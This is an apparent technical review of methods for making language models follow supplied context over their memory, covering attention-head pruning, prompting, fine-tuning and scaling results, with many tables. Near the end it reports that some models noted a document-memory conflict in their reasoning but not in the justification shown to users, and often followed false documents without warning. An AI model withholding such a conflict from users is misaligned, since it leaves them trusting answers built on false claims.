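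For the Qwen models, the head numbers that Hagström and colleagues list never go above 3 at 7B or 1 at 1.5B, although these models have 28 and 12 heads per layer. The numbers match the groups of heads that share keys and values. Either the edit pruned whole groups or the search covered only a few heads in each layer, and both would make this a rougher test of PH3 than its designers intended. The lists for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B look normal. In those models, PH3 changed the scores on conflicting Natural Questions passages by −1.2 and +2.4 points, so the weak result on realistic text doesn't depend on Qwen.

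#### DRUID

PH3's gain of 8.5 points on DRUID is the largest in the table, but it comes from the two base Qwen models, which gained 28.8 and 26.5 points. The same two models lost 20.9 and 8.4 points on relevant evidence, where the correct answer is "True" or "False". Both changes would be expected if pruning had made the models output "None" more often without improving their use of the context.

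An extreme case makes this more plausible. With PH3 *towards memory*, the instruction-tuned 7B model scored 81.4 per cent on conflicting evidence, the benchmark's highest score on DRUID conflicts, but fell from 87.8 to 3.1 per cent on relevant evidence, so it must have answered "None" to nearly everything. Fine-tuning seems to have had the opposite effect, since the instruction-tuned 1.5B model rose from 47.3 to 72.0 per cent on relevant evidence and fell from 70.3 to 14.5 per cent on conflicting evidence.

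Only 17 of DRUID's 4,302 test examples (0.4 per cent) contain irrelevant evidence, which is too few to measure the harm such evidence does. The trade-off between following conflicting context and ignoring distractions is therefore measurable only on CounterFact and Natural Questions.

### How many conflicts make the edit worthwhile

An operator can't choose which passages a search engine returns. If an edit gains $G$ points on conflicting text and loses $L$ points on irrelevant text, and conflicts make up a share $p$ of those two kinds together, the edit breaks even when

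$$pG = (1-p)L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With PH3's average results on CounterFact, $p = 33.7/(35.2+33.7)$, or 49 per cent, so pruning helps overall only when conflicts are at least about as common as irrelevant passages. For prompting, $p = 10.0/(47.4+10.0)$, or 17 per cent. Most of prompting's loss comes from the instruction-tuned 7B model, where the chosen prompt cut the score on irrelevant text from 84.5 to 35.3 per cent. The other five models lost about 2 points on average. Fine-tuning had no average loss on irrelevant text, so it has no threshold on CounterFact.

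In practice, most passages agree with what the model already knows, and on these PH3 and prompting have little effect (−0.6 and +0.9 points). In an invented mix of 1,000 requests, 30 passages conflict with the model's knowledge, 170 are irrelevant and 800 agree. At CounterFact rates, PH3 would gain about 11 answers on the conflicts but lose 57 on the irrelevant passages and 5 on the rest, a net loss of about 50. Prompting would gain 14 on the conflicts, lose 17 on the irrelevant passages and gain 7 on the rest, a net gain of about 4.

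The calculation weights all errors equally, but a company that needs its model to quote the latest dosage from a medical document might accept several distracted answers in exchange for correcting one outdated answer. The calculation also assumes that the effects on single sentences hold for real documents. On Natural Questions, PH3 lowered the average score on both kinds of text, so it would not be worthwhile there at any share of conflicts.

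### The best trade-offs, and why checking relevance is hard

To compare methods without fixing the share of each type of text in advance, Hagström and colleagues plotted faithfulness (the average score on relevant and conflicting text) against robustness (the score on irrelevant text). They kept a pairing of model and method only if no other pairing scored higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. Twelve pairings remain across the three datasets, and none of them uses PH3.

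This counts against PH3 on CounterFact, where Pythia-6.9B with a good prompt scored 99.8 on faithfulness and 86.1 on robustness. It is weaker evidence on the other datasets, because four of their six winning pairings use a 32B-parameter Qwen model and Hagström and colleagues didn't run PH3 on any model that large. With the 7B base model on DRUID, PH3 had the highest faithfulness of any method, subject to the caveat about "None" answers.

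The multi-agent method accounts for four of the twelve pairings because it ignores irrelevant text very well. In the instruction-tuned 7B model, it raised the score on irrelevant Natural Questions passages from 31.0 to 73.3 per cent, but lowered the score on conflicting passages from 65.0 to 52.2 per cent and on relevant passages from 76.2 to 66.1 per cent.

The relevance check causes much of this on CounterFact, where the same model judged only 10.7 per cent of the conflicting sentences relevant. In its feedback, it often called the text irrelevant because the text had the fact wrong, although the instructions told it to disregard its own knowledge. If a head edit were switched on only when the model judged the text relevant, the same mistake would switch the edit off in the cases that need it.

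### Suppressing memory with training, or without it

Fine-tuning and internal edits can also work together. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that feed-forward blocks, rather than attention heads, hold most of a model's stored facts. (This is a different team from the one that developed RHIO, whose first author is also named Huang.) For each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured how much more active the feed-forward block was in unfaithful answers than in faithful ones, and selected the eight layers with the largest difference. They multiply the activations in those blocks by $\lambda$ and choose $\lambda = 0$, which removes a quarter of the model's feed-forward blocks.

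They then train the edited model to give the correct answer $y$ to a question $q$ with supplied text $c$, and add a second term to the loss:

$$\big[\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big]_+ .$$

Negative values inside the brackets count as zero, so the penalty disappears once the text raises the answer's log-probability by at least $\gamma$. Training can achieve this by improving the model's use of the text or by making the answer less likely when there is no text.

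The test data are closer to what operators care about than most of the conflicts discussed so far. CoFaithfulQA contains 7,318 questions, drawn from six existing datasets, for which the model's usual answer from memory contradicts accurate evidence. Huang and colleagues also used ConFiQA, where the supplied text is deliberately false. Context recall measures how far the output matches the answer in the text. These averages are percentages calculated from the reported scores.

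| Method | CoFaithfulQA (true text) | ConFiQA (false text) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 15.2 |
| Prompt asking for an answer based on the given text | 62.2 | 23.9 |
| Prompt combining an opinion and instructions | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuning with false texts added (KAFT) | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 69.8 |

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern as CUB with different data and a different model. Every method helped on the artificial conflicts, by as much as 56 points, but the largest gain on accurate evidence was about 6 points. Prompting and COIECD slightly lowered context recall there, though one prompt lowered it by almost 8 points, so prompting isn't a safe default either. However, Huang and colleagues used two fixed prompts from earlier work, whereas CUB searched for the best wording.

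The edit contributes very little once the model has been trained. Context recall on CoFaithfulQA is 69.47 per cent without suppression and 69.54 with the full method, although suppression does reduce the share of memory answers from 7.0 to 6.2 per cent. When Huang and colleagues suppressed whole attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks, recall was 68.35 per cent, lower than with no suppression at all. This is the closest the paper comes to testing head pruning, but removing a whole attention block is much cruder than removing the heads that PH3 would pick. The paper doesn't include PH3 among its baselines.

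The effect of the suppression without training is less clear. The ablation gives 68.57 per cent context recall, about 5 points above the unmodified model, which would make it a strong training-free method. But in a separate analysis, the untrained edited model's answers were less similar to the answer in the text than the unmodified model's (0.63 against 0.81), and perplexity on the correct answer, with the text supplied, rose from 7.4 to 46.9. An edit that improves the model's use of the text shouldn't have either effect. Perhaps the version in the ablation kept some of the training.

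Without the text, perplexity on the correct answer rose from 28 to 262 after the edit and far higher after fine-tuning, as expected from the second loss term. The model usually got these questions wrong already, so the increase doesn't show how many correct facts it lost. But it does mean that fine-tuning for faithfulness can pose the same closed-book risk as pruning memory heads, and possibly a larger one.

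Another approach is to read a head's attention without changing the head. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 that concentrate on the part of a passage containing the answer. One such head is enough to locate the answer's source, and it keeps attending to the right words even when the model answers from memory instead. Basu and colleagues therefore took the words the head attends to and added them to the prompt, which improved results by up to 9 per cent on common question-answering datasets.

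That figure is the best case, not an average. Still, the idea avoids a difficulty with pruning, since it removes nothing that other requests might need. If a passage doesn't contain the answer, the head presumably still attends to some words, and adding them to the prompt could distract the model further.

The same paper gives a possible reason why pruning towards context is hard. Basu and colleagues had to patch only about ten heads to disrupt answers taken from the text, but more than thirty to disrupt answers from memory, where feed-forward blocks also mattered. Recall seems to be spread over more of the model than copying is. If so, an edit meant to suppress recall must either leave much of it intact or remove many components that have other uses.

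### Data, computing and access

The methods also differ in what they ask of the operator. The table describes them as CUB used them.

| Method | Labelled data | Extra computing for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 198 examples to choose a prompt | A few more tokens to read | Text interface |
| Multi-agent | None | Up to four model calls instead of one | Text interface |
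| ACD | None | A second prediction for every token | Token probabilities |
| COIECD | Relevant Natural Questions examples | A second prediction for every token | Token probabilities |
| PH3 | 198 examples to choose among ranked heads | None | Model internals |
| Fine-tuning | A training set from four datasets | None | Parameters, or a tuning service |

PH3 takes little compute to run but a lot to set up, because path patching needs a separate run for each head and each example. Ranking the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B on 200 prompts takes 204,800 runs, plus 400 to record the original and corrupted outputs. By comparison, trying 12 prompts on 198 examples takes 2,376 runs. Using fewer examples would reduce the number of runs for PH3, but LLaMA2-7B lost most of its gain that way in the test by Li and colleagues. All of these are forward runs on short prompts, which take much less compute than training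 on the same number of examples.

JuICE lacks PH3's run-time advantage because its second run means it needs about as much computation as contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding also did better than JuICE on NQ-Swap in the three models mentioned earlier. JuICE's stronger results on Memo-Trap may still justify the second run when the conflict is between an instruction and a familiar phrase.

Fine-tuning in CUB trains added matrices that the operator can detach, so it can be undone much like a head edit. It needs more data, but it can also learn from irrelevant passages, which PH3's head scores don't take into account. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned 7B base model averaged 62.4 per cent over the three kinds of text, up from 54.2. PH3 lowered the same model's average to 52.8.

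An ordinary customer using a model through a commercial interface can use only the methods in the first two rows of the table. Hagström and colleagues tested only those two on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Cohere's Command A. With its best prompt, GPT-4.1 rose from 25.7 to 95.6 per cent on conflicting CounterFact text and lost only 2 points on irrelevant text.

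## Results in larger and newer models

Outsiders can't change the attention heads in closed models, so all the pruning and scaling results described so far come from openly released models, most of them small. The table lists the models in which the main studies changed heads to resolve conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory.

| Intervention | Models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling one head | Pythia-1.4b, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8b | 2.8B |
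| PH3, original tests | OPT-1.3B and 2.7B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and 12B, LLaMA2-7B and 13B | 13B |
| JuICE | StableLM2-1.6B, Gemma-2b, Phi-2, LLaMA2-7B, OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B | 8B |
| PH3 in CUB | GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B (base and instruction-tuned) | 7B |

Hagström and colleagues also tested the 32B versions of Qwen2.5, but they report no PH3 scores or pruned heads for those models and don't explain why. PH3 may have required too much compute, since each 32B model needed four GPUs, compared with one for a 7B model, and path patching takes a separate run for every head.

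Huang and colleagues masked retrieval heads in a 70B model to make its answers less faithful, and Ye and colleagues strengthened attention to relevant text in Qwen3-32B. Neither group pruned memory heads to resolve a knowledge conflict.

### Whether larger models follow the text less

An edit that suppresses memory can correct more answers if the unmodified model often answers from memory. Yu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models answered from memory more often, up to 2.8B parameters. The increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often in the training data and extended to rarer ones in the larger models. This is probably because larger models have learned more countries' capitals.

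Hagström and colleagues report that as models grow, context use generally falls on CounterFact, while performance improves on Natural Questions and DRUID. They suggest that stored facts are more firmly encoded in larger models and that one sentence is not enough to override them. The three Qwen2.5 models, which differ in size, follow this pattern less consistently. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the unmodified models gave the answer that the text supports.

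| Qwen2.5 model | CounterFact, conflicting | Natural Questions, conflicting | Natural Questions, agreeing | DRUID, conflicting | DRUID, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 53.1 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 11.6 | 84.7 |
| 7B base | 36.0 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 23.6 | 91.8 |
| 32B base | 77.6 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 19.8 | 98.2 |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 31.7 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 47.3 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 25.9 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 57.1 | 87.8 |
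| 32B instruction-tuned | 4.9 | 59.9 | 81.4 | 43.2 | 97.9 |

On conflicting CounterFact text, whether the models followed the text depended far more on instruction tuning than on size. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones followed the text less, but the 32B base model followed it more than any other Qwen model. These differences nearly cancel out, and Hagström and colleagues report a correlation with size of −0.01 across the six models.

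The improvement on realistic text comes mostly from passages that agree with the true answer, and a larger model could answer many of those questions correctly without using the passage. When the Natural Questions passage was irrelevant, the three base models, from smallest to largest, still gave the true answer in 22.0, 39.0 and 47.7 per cent of cases. On conflicting passages, where prior knowledge of the true answer doesn't help, the 32B base model was only about a point better than the 7B one, and the 32B instruction-tuned model did worse than the 1.5B one.

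The kind of error changed more clearly. On conflicting Natural Questions passages, the 1.5B base model gave the true answer 7.7 per cent of the time and an answer matching neither the passage nor the truth about 51 per cent of the time. For the 32B base model, these shares were 20.8 and about 12.5 per cent. The small model mostly failed to find the answer or remembered something wrong, while most of the large model's errors were correct memories, which pruning memory heads should fix. PH3 may therefore be more likely to help on these passages at 32B than at 7B, where it slightly lowered the scores, but none of these studies tested this.

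### Whether the gain from pruning grows or shrinks

Pruning shows no sign of failing in models of up to 13B parameters when tested on the kind of fact used to choose the heads. LLaMA2-13B gained 52.7 points on World Capital, the most of the eight models that Jin and colleagues tested. But those models come from five families, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

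CUB allows a cleaner comparison, though of only two sizes. The table gives PH3's results towards context on CounterFact.

| Qwen2.5 model | Conflicting text, before and after | Gain | Irrelevant text, before and after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 53.1 → 99.0 | 45.9 | 80.0 → 62.5 | 17.5 |
| 7B base | 36.0 → 96.3 | 60.3 | 79.0 → 16.7 | 62.3 |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 31.7 → 42.5 | 10.8 | 86.2 → 59.8 | 26.4 |
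| 7B instruction-tuned | 25.9 → 84.0 | 58.1 | 84.5 → 54.1 | 30.4 |

Pruning had a stronger effect in the larger models but was no more selective. From 1.5B to 7B, the average gain on conflicts rose from 28 to 59 points, and the average loss on irrelevant text rose from 22 to 46 points.

The 1.5B instruction-tuned model lowers the average for its size, but it may have received a weaker edit, because the tuning procedure pruned three heads in that model and seven to thirteen in the others. When that model is excluded, the 7B models still gained more than the 1.5B base model (59 points against 46), but the comparison then includes only one 1.5B model. On conflicting Natural Questions passages, PH3 lowered all four scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points, so there is no gain to compare.

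### What CUB's correlations measure

Hagström and colleagues also calculated, for the Qwen models only, how scores under each method correlate with model size and with instruction tuning. They report the correlations above 0.3 or below −0.3, seven of which are for PH3.

| PH3 direction and type of text | Property of the model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Towards memory, Natural Questions, agreeing | Size | 0.37 |
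| Towards memory, Natural Questions, conflicting | Size | 0.33 |
| Towards memory, DRUID, irrelevant | Size | −0.33 |
| Towards memory, DRUID, conflicting | Instruction tuning | 0.77 |
| Towards memory, DRUID, agreeing | Instruction tuning | −0.72 |
| Towards context, DRUID, irrelevant | Instruction tuning | 0.65 |
| Towards context, CounterFact, conflicting | Instruction tuning | −0.43 |

These correlations use the final score, so they don't measure what PH3 changed. With two sizes and equally many answers from each, the rank correlation between size and a score of 0 or 1 reduces to

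$$\rho = \frac{p_{7} - p_{1.5}}{2\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}},$$

where $p_{1.5}$ and $p_{7}$ are the average scores at the two sizes and $\bar p$ is the average of both. For the first row, $p_{1.5}$ is 0.341 and $p_{7}$ is 0.715, which gives 0.37, exactly the published value. The same four models without any intervention give 0.18, so about half of the correlation was there before anyone pruned a head.

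The other half, the positive correlation, means that PH3 did less damage at 7B, not that it helped larger models. PH3 lowered the scores of the two 1.5B models by 24.6 and 21.3 points, lowered the 7B base model's by 5.2 and raised the 7B instruction-tuned model's by 0.2. This difference may have little to do with size, because tuning selected six heads in each of the 1.5B models but only three and one in the 7B models.

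A final score can also hide a real difference in gains. When PH3 is used to steer models towards context on conflicting CounterFact text, the same formula gives a correlation of only 0.24 between final score and model size, which is too low to appear in the published table. Yet the average gain was twice as large at 7B.

The match with the formula also indicates that the calculation treats every answer as a separate observation. There are about 1,650 agreeing passages per model, so random error from the choice of questions is small, but there are only four models. A result from two sizes of one family can't establish a trend. The correlations with instruction tuning have the same limitation. The correlations of 0.77 and −0.72 probably both reflect the excess of "None" answers on DRUID described earlier. The correlation of 0.65 is based on 17 examples per model.

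### Obstacles in larger and newer architectures

Larger models have more heads to search. Yu and colleagues had 384 in Pythia-1.4b, while LLaMA2-70B has 5,120. Path patching with 200 prompts would take about a million runs in LLaMA2-70B, five times as many as in LLaMA2-7B, and each run would need roughly ten times the compute. With more heads, the top score is also likely to be slightly higher by chance. If the scores were pure noise, the best of 384 would be about 3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 5,120 about 3.7.

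Choosing a fixed number of heads avoids tuning that number for each model, but can include heads that don't help. Pham and colleagues selected 30 heads for each of the two competing answers in models with 25 to 32 heads per layer. Filtering the selected heads improved JuICE in every model and on both datasets, although the conflicts they studied were within the model's memory.

Many newer models also share keys and values between heads to save memory. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads use each set. If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its contribution is

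$$o_i^{(h)} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(g)}\Big) W_O^{(h)}.$$

Multiplying $v_j^{(g)}$ by $\alpha$, as Yu and colleagues did in models without shared values, would rescale all seven heads that share it. Applying $\alpha$ to one head's weighted sum before it reaches the output matrix rescales only that head. An edit written for older models could easily miss this difference, which might explain the unusually low head numbers in CUB's Qwen results.

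Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the logit of Warsaw, which leads London by 3. Pruning one leaves Warsaw ahead by 2, and London takes the lead only when all four are pruned. A search that tests one head at a time can therefore underrate all four, and removing them together may disrupt whatever else they do. Redundancy has limits even in large models, though, since masking 100 retrieval heads greatly reduced faithfulness at 70B.

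Mixture-of-experts models add another way for an early edit to have unexpected effects. Their feed-forward layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token based on its hidden state. Pruning a head changes that state, which could send the token to different experts and change which stored facts the model retrieves.

Instruction tuning changes both a model's starting behaviour and how much a good prompt helps. In CUB, the best prompt raised the 32B instruction-tuned Qwen model's score on conflicting CounterFact text from 4.9 to 95.3 per cent, but lowered its score on irrelevant text by about 23 points. An edit to the model's attention heads would have to improve on these prompted results.

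### Models that reason before answering

Hagström and colleagues left reasoning models out of CUB so that the models tested would be compatible with the methods. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, and the edit acts on all of them. The reasoning also becomes part of the model's input. If the model writes "the document gives London, but the capital is Warsaw", both cities are available to copy, and an edit that suppresses recall no longer favours London. Researchers would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer to see where an edit failed.

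*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), the closest recent test of heads and reasoning, steers attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning. The settings were chosen on validation data and tested on 256 separate problems. Steering gave no consistent improvement, whether the heads were selected for the purpose or at random. In one setting, steering all 22 heads improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7, a split that chance alone would often produce. This is some evidence that changing heads doesn't easily improve multi-step reasoning, but the experiment didn't test context faithfulness.

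None of the studies discussed here pruned or scaled heads to raise context faithfulness in a model with more than 13B parameters, a mixture-of-experts model, or a model that reasons at length before answering. Studies not covered here may have done so.

### How much recent models leave to correct

On simple facts, recent models leave interventions very little to correct. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, when models were given a single false sentence, only Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, failed to follow it in more than 4 per cent of cases. It followed the text for 94.7 per cent of the most obscure subjects but only 72.0 per cent of the most famous.

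Most of the 60 cases in which Llama did not follow the false statement in its context involved facts it had already learned. In some others, the statement was plainly impossible, such as that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A head edit that forced the model to answer from such a statement would raise its context faithfulness without making it more useful.

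These rates are high partly because the models answered only 39.6 to 62.0 per cent of the questions correctly without any text. When the prompt repeated Llama's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model switched in 83.0 per cent of cases where that answer had been wrong and 56.6 per cent where it had been right. A test restricted to questions the models answer correctly without any text would leave more for an intervention to correct.

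Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. This team is separate from the one that studied steering on long documents. They took exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. A language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The tested models received the document with the question and had to choose an option and justify it briefly.

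The models chose the document's answer in most cases, even though they could answer correctly without the document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often. On FaithEval, an existing benchmark whose texts often contradict common sense, the models usually rejected the document's answer. Whether a model follows a document therefore depends heavily on how plausible the document is, and recent models may most need help following accurate documents that report something surprising.

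Only about a third of the responses alerted the reader to a conflict between the document and the model's memory. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. In every model, responses that mentioned it were more likely to keep the answer from memory. An edit that suppresses memory could therefore raise context faithfulness while making these warnings rarer. A score based only on the chosen answer would not measure the drop in warnings.

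Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. As the false claim became more plausible, the share of responses that carried out the request rose from roughly 80 per cent to nearly all, and the share that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for almost all the refusals. Refusing is different from answering from memory, and there is no reason to expect pruning memory heads to prevent it.

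Outsiders could try the edit on the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models in these tests, whose parameters are public, but not on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 are the most likely to depart from the text after giving their own answer, so they are better test cases than a model that already follows the text 99 per cent of the time.
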